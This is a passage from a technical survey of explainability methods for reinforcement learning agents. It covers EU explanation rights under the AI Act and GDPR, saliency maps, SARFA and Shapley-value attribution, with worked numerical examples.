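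Relevance scores could supply some of the main elements of the insurer's decision, but they could not show what role the system played, such as whether an employee considered the output or simply copied it. That role matters because recital 171, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article, describes Article 86 as having innovative potential but being weak on enforcement and accountability.

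It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply. The Omnibus did not postpone its chapter, so on the wording of Article 113, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk starts only in December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only under a contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because only the preamble mentions one.

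The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

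A bare list of relevance scores would probably fail this test. The customer cannot tell from an entry such as "income: −0.4" what income would have got her the contract. Scores in familiar units with stated comparison values, like those for the insulin dose, come closer to passing, and a counterfactual comes closer still. The words "actually applied" also make fidelity a legal requirement, so a clear explanation of something the system did not do would fail.

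A patient whose insulin pump delivers doses without anyone approving them might be able to claim an explanation under the GDPR, if a court accepts that a dose is a decision with a serious enough effect. The claim is much weaker if a doctor genuinely weighs each recommendation, because the decision is then not solely automated.

### Whom the methods have served

Heuillet and colleagues also name the target audiences of 15 methods they reviewed. They list experts for 14, people affected by decisions for 5, developers for 3, executives for 2 and regulators for none. Nine of the methods are for experts alone. Heuillet and colleagues see this as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning in the real world, because even promising approaches lacked concrete explanations for end users.

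"Experts" is a loose label, however. Many of the agents in the table play games or move objects with a robot arm, and it is hard to say who their equivalent of the doctor would be. In their discussion, Heuillet and colleagues write of "technical domain experts and researchers", but their audience table places researchers among the developers. So the methods probably serve developers better and doctors worse than the counts suggest.

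Puiutta and Veith similarly complained that only 5 of the 13 methods they selected came with an evaluation of whether non-experts were satisfied with the explanations or found them useful. They also cited a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of single actions. If that preference is general, it counts against presenting relevance scores one decision at a time, at least to lay people.

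A good reply to this criticism is that debugging by experts is a legitimate first use. A fault in a trained agent may lie in the reward, the encoding of the observations, the network or the training algorithm. Helping to find such faults is one of the two main reasons Heuillet and colleagues give for explaining agents. Krajna and colleagues list debugging among four uses of explanations, and report that explanations have already exposed mistaken assumptions in optimisation methods and led to a better algorithm. Patients would also benefit if a developer discovered that their dosing agent relied on serial numbers, even if the patients never saw a relevance score.

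The reply justifies these methods as tools for developers, but the surveys make broader claims for the field. Heuillet and colleagues also argue that society will not fully accept agents that can't explain themselves, and Puiutta and Veith cite users' trust and the GDPR. Success in debugging would not support these claims, which need evidence from the people concerned. Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts in particular can be hard to recruit for tests.

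Such evidence was still scarce when Saulières listed the field's unmet needs in 2026. Only 55 of the 238 papers directly within the field (23%) included a user study. The share was 38% among Puiutta and Veith's 13 methods, but the two selections are too different to show a decline. Saulières argues that every method should have at least one user study, and that researchers should consider its end users during development, whether domain experts, developers or lay people.

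The other needs on the list are more comparisons between methods, more varied measures of quality with a unified way of applying them, and better user interfaces. Most user studies provide an interface, but it is often basic. Saulières considers the interface as important as the method, and recommends following the example of the visual toolkits that some researchers have built for exploring an agent's policy.

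## Saliency maps: relevance from gradients, attention and perturbation

The cart-pole agent observes four features, so its relevance scores fit into a small table. A frame of an Atari game has 33,600 pixels, too many for a readable table, so researchers draw the scores as a saliency map instead. Saliency maps are the most common way of explaining agents that act on images, as Huber, Limmer and André note in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021).

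Two saliency maps of the same frame can look alike but measure different things. Brightness may show how steeply the output changes with each pixel, how much attention weight the network gave to an area, or how much covering part of the frame changed the output.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

Simonyan and colleagues drew gradient maps for image classifiers, and in 2016, as Cheng and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues extended them to agents. The method takes one state and one output. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, derive it for action values. Close to a given frame s₀, the action value is roughly a linear function of the pixels:

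Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

For each pixel, the vector w contains the rate at which Q rises as that pixel gets brighter. A single backward pass through the network produces all of these rates. Many papers call the result Jacobian saliency.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can make a decisive feature look unimportant. Suppose the toy cart-pole policy turns its sum z = 2 × angle + angular velocity into a probability of pushing right, 1/(1 + e^(−100z)). If the pole is upright and still, z is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the gradient for the angle is 50. In the sample state, z is 0.061, the probability is 0.998 and the gradient for the angle is 0.45. The lean almost determines the decision in this state, yet the angle's score is more than a hundred times smaller than when the pole is upright and still.

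Integrated gradients, which Cheng and colleagues mention as another option for agents, avoid this problem. The method averages each feature's gradient along a straight path from a reference state to the real one, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. With the upright, still pole as the reference, the probability rises by 0.50 along the path, and the method attributes 0.38 of the rise to the angle and 0.12 to the angular velocity. As with replacement values, a different reference state would give different scores.

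Gradients also measure the effect of changing each pixel alone, even when pixels can only change together. For example, a screen might have three pixels, with a ball that always lights up exactly one of them, and a network that computes Q = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + 5.1x₃. The gradients are 5, 5 and 5.1, so all three pixels look important. But Q is 5 when the ball is in either of the first two positions and 5.1 when it is in the third, so the ball's position hardly affects Q. The large gradients describe what would happen if a second pixel lit up while the first stayed on, which never happens in this game.

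Real frames have the same problem on a larger scale. A step along the gradient changes thousands of pixels by slightly different amounts, which gives a speckled picture that would never appear in the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blame this for the poor quality of Jacobian maps. They grant that gradients are quick to compute and have a clear mathematical meaning, but say the changes they describe may have no physical meaning.

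Some variants, such as Grad-CAM, produce cleaner, smoother saliency maps. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a convolutional network, which are grids of numbers that show where its filters responded. As Saulières explains, it weights each grid by its importance to the output, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero. The result can't show finer detail than the grids, which are much coarser than the image.

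Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides up the output's value instead of computing derivatives. If a neuron has a relevance of 4 and received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those two neurons get relevances of 3 and 1. This division repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer this method because its maps are typically sharper than gradient maps and need less computation than perturbation maps.

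The rules for dividing relevance must suit the layer type, and contributions with opposite signs need extra rules. The pixel scores sum to the output's value, but that does not make the division correct, since assigning the whole value to one pixel would give the same sum.

### Attention built into the agent

Designers can also build a network that has to select parts of the image in order to act. Mott, Zoran and colleagues did this for 57 Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019).

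Their agent's first layers turn each frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations. Each location has a key, which the agent uses to find it, and a value, which is the information the location can pass on. The part of the network that chooses actions forms four queries from its memory of the previous step. The agent compares each query with every key, then uses a softmax to turn the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With only three locations and match scores of 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

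The agent then adds up the values of all locations, using these proportions as weights. The grid of weights is the attention map. The part that chooses the action receives only the four sums from the frame, along with the queries and the last action and reward. This restriction did not make the agent play worse overall. Its median score was 407% on a scale where 100% is human level, compared with 285% and 45% for two agents without attention.

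Some of the maps are easy to interpret. In Ms. Pac-Man, the bright areas run along the paths the player could take next. Mott and colleagues describe a "trip wire" in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The attention settles on a point in the ball's path, and the agent moves when the ball gets there.

To check that the attention weights are connected with the agent's actions, they pasted an extra fish into frames of the submarine game Seaquest, at a place and time where none had appeared in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. In a second test, on four games, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero. The agent played about as well as before, so it made little use of information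 from the areas with low weights.

These tests make it likely that the agent relies on the bright areas, but attention weights don't explain why it chose an action. A weight of 0.84 on a ghost's location shows that most of the information in that sum came from there. The weight would be the same whether the ghost made the agent turn left, made it turn right or had no effect on the choice.

A location in the grid also does not correspond neatly to one piece of the picture. Given the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues report, each location draws on a patch at least 20 pixels wide, and the network's memory adds information from earlier frames and neighbouring patches. They acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story". In *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) tried an attention-based design that played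 well, but its maps did not explain the agent's actions well enough, so George moved on to another.

Sharper attention maps can also make the agent worse. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added a small attention module to a standard Atari network. The module multiplies the features at each location by a positive weight, and the map shades the patch of the image that each location draws on. With the standard layers, the agent scored about as well as the original network (the "free lunch" of the title), but the patches were large and the maps coarse. Layers with smaller patches gave sharper maps, but the average score in the shooting game BeamRider fell to 866, from 6,949 for the original network.

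Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps from several designs with recorded eye movements of human players, and no design was clearly the best match. Even a clear best match would have been evidence of plausibility, not fidelity, because an agent can play well without using the parts of the screen that people watch.

### Hiding parts of the input

Perturbation methods are model-agnostic, so they work with any kind of network. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, describe the general recipe:

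1. Change one feature of the state s to get a perturbed state s′.
2. Run the agent on s′.
3. Score the feature by how much the output for s′ differs from the output for s.
4. Go back to s and repeat with the next feature.

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion sensitivity. A program slides a square of a single colour over the frame and records how far the value of the chosen action falls at each position. But the square also adds new edges and colours to the frame. Greydanus and colleagues note that a grey square might raise a classifier's confidence that an image shows an elephant.

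LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues developed for classifiers, hides several areas at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the image with different combinations of superpixels blacked out and runs the agent on each copy. Finally, it fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the agent's output from which superpixels are visible. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's weight in the simple model is its relevance score.

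A weighted sum can't represent features that matter only together. Suppose Q is 10 if the ball and the paddle are both visible, and 4 otherwise. If all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting sum is 2.5, plus 3 if the ball is visible and 3 if the paddle is visible. It predicts 8.5 for the real frame, where Q is 10, and 2.5 for the frame with neither object, where Q is 4. The equal scores are reasonable, but they don't show that each object raises Q only when the other is visible.

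LIME's scores also depend on how a segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels. If the ball shares a superpixel with some of the background, both get the same score. Huber and colleagues tried three of these algorithms and 4,918 combinations of settings in all before comparing LIME with other perturbation methods on Atari agents. A developer who adjusts the settings until the map looks right risks choosing the most plausible map instead of the most faithful one.

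### Blurring the frame

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to remove information from an image without adding any. Their solution was to smudge it. For a frame I and a pixel (i, j), the perturbed frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades to 0 a few pixels away. The new frame is the old one with a soft smudge around that pixel.

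Their agents have an actor and a critic, and each gets its own map:

Policy saliency: S_π = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Value saliency: S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π_u are the logits, the actor's raw scores before a softmax turns them into probabilities, and the double bars mean summing the squared differences over all actions. If a smudge on the paddle changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0.5) and the value from 9.3 to 8.3, the policy saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625 and the value saliency is ½ × 1 = 0.5. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues smudged only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs for an 80 × 80 frame instead of 6,400.

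They also suggest that these maps are easier to read than gradient maps because the smudge changes the image in a way people can recognise, by removing local detail. Gradient maps also measure how the output responds to a change in the image, but they allow any change.

Their best-known result concerns an agent that plays Pong, a simple version of table tennis. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

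The saliency maps suggested a different explanation. As the ball approached, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, the saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues reasoned that because the ball and the opponent move fully predictably, the agent had learned a precise series of movements that was almost certain to win the point. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent and was not robust.

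That explanation fits the maps, but so do others. The smudge affects only the current frame, and this agent has a memory, so it could have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames. A blurred ball also has the same centre as a sharp one, so the agent may still have located it. Testing whether the agent was following a fixed routine would require changing the opponent or the ball's path and observing the result. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object more generally that explanations based on such maps are often unfalsifiable, and recommend using the maps to form hypotheses.

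The formulas have weaknesses of their own. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so a bright area may count for or against the chosen action. The policy formula also sums changes over all actions, although a user usually wants only one explained.

### Masking whole objects

Iyer and colleagues address both weaknesses, and also replace pixels with objects, which people find easier to talk about. They first locate the objects by template matching: a program slides a small picture of a ghost, for example, across the frame and notes where it fits. They then paint over one object at a time with the background colour and compare the action values:

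w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s_o is the frame without the object. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence promises future reward, and a negative w a "bad" one. If Ms. Pac-Man's move to the right has a Q of 10, and Q falls to 8 without a nearby pellet but rises to 13 without a nearby ghost, the pellet scores +2 and the ghost −3.

With few objects on the screen, the calculation is quick. But someone has to supply a template for every kind of object, and anything without a template gets no score. Some of the edited frames also show impossible game states, most obviously when Ms. Pac-Man is removed.

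Object masking also gives scores to features that affect the value of the state but not the choice of action, like the angle of the pole that was sure to fall. For example, a ghost that lowers the Q-values of all four directions by 3 gets a score of −3 for each direction.

### SARFA: separating the chosen action from the rest

Puri and colleagues use a chess position to show how saliency methods can highlight a piece that is irrelevant to the chosen move. With White to play, the chess engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen and is protected by a white knight. The white queen, on d1, has no part in this plan. But removing it lowers the value of every move, because White is much worse off without a queen, so both object masking and the blur method's formulas mark it as important.

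A different problem is that the formula for policy saliency highlights a black pawn on c6. Removing the pawn does not affect the value of bishop to b6, but it makes another move, bishop to b4, more attractive, and the formula responds to changes in any action.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to give both pieces low scores. It needs only the Q values before and after the perturbation, which in chess means removing a piece. The calculation starts with a softmax over the Q values, which gives the chosen action â a share of the total:

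P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If the perturbation changes all the Q values by the same amount, as it does for the queen, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

For the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the others, which gives the shares P_rem. It then measures how much these shares change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

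D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) × ln[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the other actions keep their shares, and approaches 0 as the shares change more. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. An ordinary average would not work here, because a feature with Δp = 0 and K = 1 would score 0.5.

A small example shows how well this works. An agent has three actions with Q values of 2, 1 and 0, and chooses the first. Perturbing feature A lowers all three values by 1, as with the queen. Perturbing feature B lowers only the chosen action's value, to 0. Perturbing feature C raises only the second action's value, to 2.5, as with the pawn. The fourth column uses the blur method's policy formula, treating the Q values as logits.

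| Feature | Q after perturbation | Object masking | Policy formula | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.453 | 1 | 0.624 |
| C | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.306 | 0.892 | 0.456 |

For feature C, the chosen action's share falls from 0.665 to 0.359, so Δp = 0.306. The other two actions' shares of the remainder change from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.924 and 0.076, which gives D = 0.121 and K = 0.892.

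SARFA handles feature A correctly, while both older formulas give it a substantial score. The policy formula does so even though the action probabilities have not changed, because it compares logits rather than probabilities.

The method does less well on feature C, which should score close to zero by Puri and colleagues' standard but gets 0.456, about three quarters of B's score. The relevance term K barely lowers the score, which would be 0.469 if K were 1. A larger effect on the second action would not lower it either. If perturbing C raised that action's value without limit, K would fall only to 0.76 while Δp rose to 0.67, and the score would rise to 0.71, above B's. Object masking, the older method, meets the standard better here because it gives C exactly 0.

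A score of zero for C is appropriate if the question is only what makes the first action good. But without C, the agent would switch to the second action, because 2.5 is more than 2. An explanation of why the agent chose the first action instead of the second should therefore include C, and object masking would leave it out.

K has no effect for an agent with two actions, such as the cart-pole agent. Only one action remains besides the chosen one, so its share is always 1 and K is always 1. SARFA scores also depend on the units of the reward. If all the Q values in the example were a tenth as large, the agent would make the same choices, but B's score would fall from 0.62 to 0.09. Scores for agents with different reward scales are therefore not comparable.

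Puri and colleagues found in their own tests that SARFA matched chess experts' choice of important pieces better than the two older methods did. In the example, at least, its advantage comes almost entirely from the softmax over all actions, which removes changes that affect every action equally.

### Saliency methods since 2025

Older studies mostly showed a few frames from a trained agent and let the reader judge. Recent work tends to measure saliency over many frames and then test the explanations it suggests. Beylier and colleagues add up the relevance of each object's pixels, average the totals over 50 fixed frames, and repeat this throughout training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in an object's share of the relevance must come from the network.

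They applied this to four learning algorithms, with ten agents for each. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn action values, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO, which learn a policy directly. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The researchers also found the reliance on bricks when they replaced relevance propagation with two gradient methods and a perturbation method.

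This is much better evidence than the reading of the Pong agent, because the maps led to a prediction that could have failed. But the method requires someone to define the objects in advance, and large objects collect relevance from more pixels. Comparing different agents on the same frames largely avoids the second problem.

Saliency maps can also be used in training. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of Q with respect to each pixel, masks all but the top-ranked pixels, and uses the result to teach the network which parts of the image to represent. A misleading map could then affect what the agent learns as well as misinform a reader.

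Much of the newest work is about robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by maximizing reward, but the same methods apply because the models also map observations to actions.

Masking experiments on such robots show that policies for the same tasks can rely on different things. In *VLA-Trace* (2026), replacing the target object with background lowered the average success of one model, π0.5, by 76 points. Another model, OpenVLA, lost 48 points when the target was masked and 69 when the robot was. *See like a Robot* (2026) pairs gradient maps with a control for how much of the image is hidden. Hiding the target and the robot reduced success more than hiding equally large areas elsewhere, where success rates were about 52%.

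*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) combines gradients with attention. The robot policy refines random noise into a sequence of movements over 32 steps, using attention at each step. The method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient, with respect to that weight, of the summed squares of the movement outputs. It then keeps the positive results and combines them across layers and steps. That sum measures the size of the movements, so a patch that changes only their direction could score too low.

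On Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks, hiding the 10% of image patches that GRAF-VLA ranked highest reduced the robot's success rate to 19%. Hiding the patches with the most attention reduced it to 35% at best, and hiding random patches reduced it to 66%. On a second benchmark, LIBERO, attention alone did better than GRAF-VLA. Hiding its top 10% of patches left a success rate of 42%, compared with 60% for GRAF-VLA. Agrawal and colleagues tuned the settings of their own method but not those of the attention method, so even the Meta-World result may overstate GRAF-VLA's advantage.

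Their maps also highlight corners of the image that have nothing to do with the task. The researchers attribute this to a known tendency of vision transformers, the type of network that processes the images, to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If so, the score is faithful to the network, but a person who sees a bright corner will wrongly conclude that the robot is using what appears there.

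The Meta-World results also depend on how long the test lasts. Attention alone did slightly better than GRAF-VLA when Agrawal and colleagues compared only the next planned movements with and without the hidden patches. But GRAF-VLA's patches proved far more important when the robot had to act on the masked images for a whole episode, because small errors can add up or cancel out as the robot moves. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore reruns the entire episode after each change to the input and scores it by whether the robot still completes the task.

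## Shapley values: dividing credit among an agent's inputs

Shapley values measure what each feature adds to every possible combination of the others, so they can divide credit between features that substitute for each other, such as the direction and the distance on the road sign. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In explanations of agents, the features are the players and the agent's output is the proceeds.

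### Three parties and four axioms

A cooperative game has n players and a characteristic function v. For any group of players C, v(C) is the payoff that the group can achieve without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum covers every group C that leaves out player i, and |C| is the number of players in C. The last bracket is the player's marginal contribution, the change in payoff when i joins C. The factor in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders.

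Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A vote passes with a simple majority, so v is 1 for any two or three parties together and 0 for a single party. In every joining order, the second party to arrive turns a minority into a majority. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, including the party with 2 seats. The formula gives the same value for the small party, which contributes 1 when it joins either large party alone, with a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 in each case.

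Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the payoff of all the players minus the payoff of none.
- **Linearity:** if one game's payoffs are a weighted sum of two other games' payoffs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- **Nullity:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.

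Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three properties but gives credit to players who contribute nothing.

For an agent, v(C) is the output when the agent knows only the features in C. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the output is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The simple scores for the insulin dose followed the same rule. The Shapley calculation becomes worthwhile when features interact. For example, if Q is 10 when the ball and the paddle are both visible and 4 otherwise, the ball adds 0 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second. Its score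 is the average of the two, 3, and the paddle's score is the same.

Most researchers compute Shapley values with SHAP, a software package by Lundberg and Lee. Its KernelSHAP algorithm is a version of LIME that weights the combinations of features so that the fitted scores are Shapley values. In the ball and paddle example, it fits a value of 4 plus 3 for each visible object. This is exact for the real frame and for the frame with neither object, where LIME's fit was off by 1.5 each time. But it predicts 7 when only one object is visible, and the true value is 4.

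### Two ways to replace an unknown feature

The characteristic function needs a stand-in for the unknown features. The two usual solutions average the output f over their possible values:

Conditional: v(C) = E[f(X) | X_C = x_C]

Marginal: v(C) = E[f(x_C, X_rest)]

Suppose the car's whole trip has two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. To hide the direction at the first junction, conditional replacement draws a direction only from signs that give 10 miles, so the direction is always right. Marginal replacement draws the direction from all the signs on the trip, so half the time it gives the car a sign that points left at 10 miles, a combination that never occurs on the trip.

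Conditional replacement can instead credit a feature that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this for the model that outputs the first of two equal features, which are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional replacement gives each feature 0.25, while marginal replacement gives the first 0.5 and the second nothing.

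Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement by distinguishing a feature in the world from the number fed into the program. They argue that to learn what the program does with an input, one should set that number and leave the other inputs as they usually are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal averages correct and the conditional definition wrong, and they warn against "improving" the approximation.

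Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. If a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, marginal replacement will almost always break that rule, so the scores depend on how the model responds to inputs unlike any in its training data. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved fairly on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the scores made the models look fair.

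Conditional replacement requires estimating how every group of features relates to the rest, and a redundant feature can change all the scores. Suppose the game with the ball and the paddle also displays the paddle's position as a number. The number gives the same information as seeing the paddle, so the ball's score rises from 3 to 4, while the paddle and the number get 1 each, even though the agent plays exactly as before.

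Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional replacement for agents because they see no way to interpret a policy's response to a state that can't exist. They also argue that neural networks tend to use every feature a little, so features with no influence are rare outside contrived examples. This argument is weak, because conditional replacement can also give a large score to a feature the network barely uses.

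### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares marginal replacement with a causal alternative on a real robot arm. The agent moves a lever to a target angle. It observes eight features: three joint angles, how far the gripper is open, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the joints and open or close the gripper.

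*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, offers a causal alternative that treats the known features as if someone had set them in the physical world, and lets the unknown features respond. Bending the arm's elbow moves its gripper, so the elbow's angle gets credit for this indirect effect as well as for its direct effect on the network. Marginal replacement counts only direct effects. The causal method needs an order of causes. Remman and colleagues used their knowledge of the robot to put the joint angles before the distances and the lever's current angle last.

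Remman and colleagues examined three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. The causal method generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. During the pull, the two distances made up over half of the total size of the KernelSHAP scores for three of the four outputs. At the moment of grasping, the causal method gave the lever's current angle the lowest score overall. Remman and colleagues found this curious, since the arm needs information about the lever's position. They suspect the method gave some of the angle's credit to features earlier in the order.

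The researchers conclude that causal knowledge can make explanations agree better with human intuition. Such agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but they did not test which scores matched the network better. The joint angles scored higher partly because the researchers had put them early in the order. One link in that order was doubtful, because the software forced the researchers to treat the joint angles as a cause of the gripper's opening.

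### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

To keep behaviour, outcomes and predictions apart, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework called SVERL, which Beechey and colleagues extended in 2025. Each of the three has its own characteristic function:

| What to explain | v(C), when only the features in C are known in state s |
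|---|---|
| Behaviour | The average probability of the action, over the states the agent visits that match s on the features in C |
| Outcome | The return the agent would actually get if it acted on those average probabilities in s and normally everywhere else |
| Prediction | The average estimate of the return, over the same matching states |

All three use conditional replacement by default, weighting states by how often the agent visits them. For behaviour, Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all policies that use only the features in C, this average has the smallest expected squared difference from the agent's own probabilities. *ReShap* (2026) uses the same kind of conditional function to turn a trained policy into a simpler one that people can read.

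The outcome function is the only one of the three that measures the consequences of acting with less information. If the pole is certain to fall whatever the agent does, hiding its angle can't change the return, so the angle's outcome score is zero. The angle's prediction score is strongly negative, because the angle reveals that the episode is about to end. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) note in *BXRL* that a feature deeply involved in how the environment works can therefore have an outcome score of zero if it doesn't help the agent choose. They also propose replacing the return with a measure of a habit, such as how strongly a driving agent tends to tailgate, but they haven't implemented the idea.

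### The road signs worked through

In the road-sign example, every turn gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the return is 8 either way. At the second junction, turning left gives a return of 9, while turning right takes the car off the map and gives −1.

Agent A uses only the direction, agent B can use either item, and both guess if they see nothing they can use. The table gives v for each combination of known features and the resulting Shapley values.

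| What is explained | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Direction's score | Distance's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction, probability of turning right, A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First junction, probability of turning right, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First junction, return, A and B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second junction, return, A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
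| Second junction, return, B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| First junction, predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction, predicted return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For agent B at the first junction, the direction adds 0.5 to the probability of turning right if it is added first, and nothing if the distance is already known. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25, and the distance gets the same. Shapley values therefore credit both items, whereas hiding one at a time credited neither. Neither item gets any credit for the return, because a wrong guess at this junction doesn't lower it.

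A wrong guess does matter at the second junction, where a car that guesses earns 9 half the time and −1 half the time, or 4 on average. Agent A's improvement from 4 to 9 comes entirely from the direction. Agent B could have made the same improvement with either item, so the two items share the 5 points.

The predictions work differently. An observer who can't see the sign expects 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Learning that the distance is 10 miles lowers the prediction to 8. Learning that the sign points right does the same, because on this trip only the sign far from the destination points right.

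The two agents take the same turns whenever they can read the whole sign. Their scores differ only because of what they would do with part of the sign missing. A real network has no rule for missing features, so the person explaining it has to assume one, and that assumption can determine the scores. In this example, conditional replacement always gives agent B's scores, even if the network reads only the direction. Marginal replacement gives agent A's scores for such a network. For a network that reads both items, marginal replacement also requires the network's response to a sign pointing left at 10 miles, which the car has never met. Beechey and colleagues leave the choice of method to the user, but insist that the user understand the assumption behind it.

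Averaging scores to get a global explanation can hide a feature's influence. In the example, the direction raises the probability of turning right by 0.25 at the first junction and lowers it by 0.25 at the second, so its average score is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that averaging behaviour or prediction scores over the states the agent visits gives zero for every feature and every policy. Averages of outcome scores need not be zero, but Beechey and colleagues aren't sure how useful those averages are.

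### Why SHAP on a value function does not explain performance

Several researchers have applied SHAP to an agent's value function, for example in work on power grids and traffic signals. The value function estimates how well the agent will do, and hiding a feature from it changes only that estimate. The calculation still assumes that the agent sees every feature when it acts.

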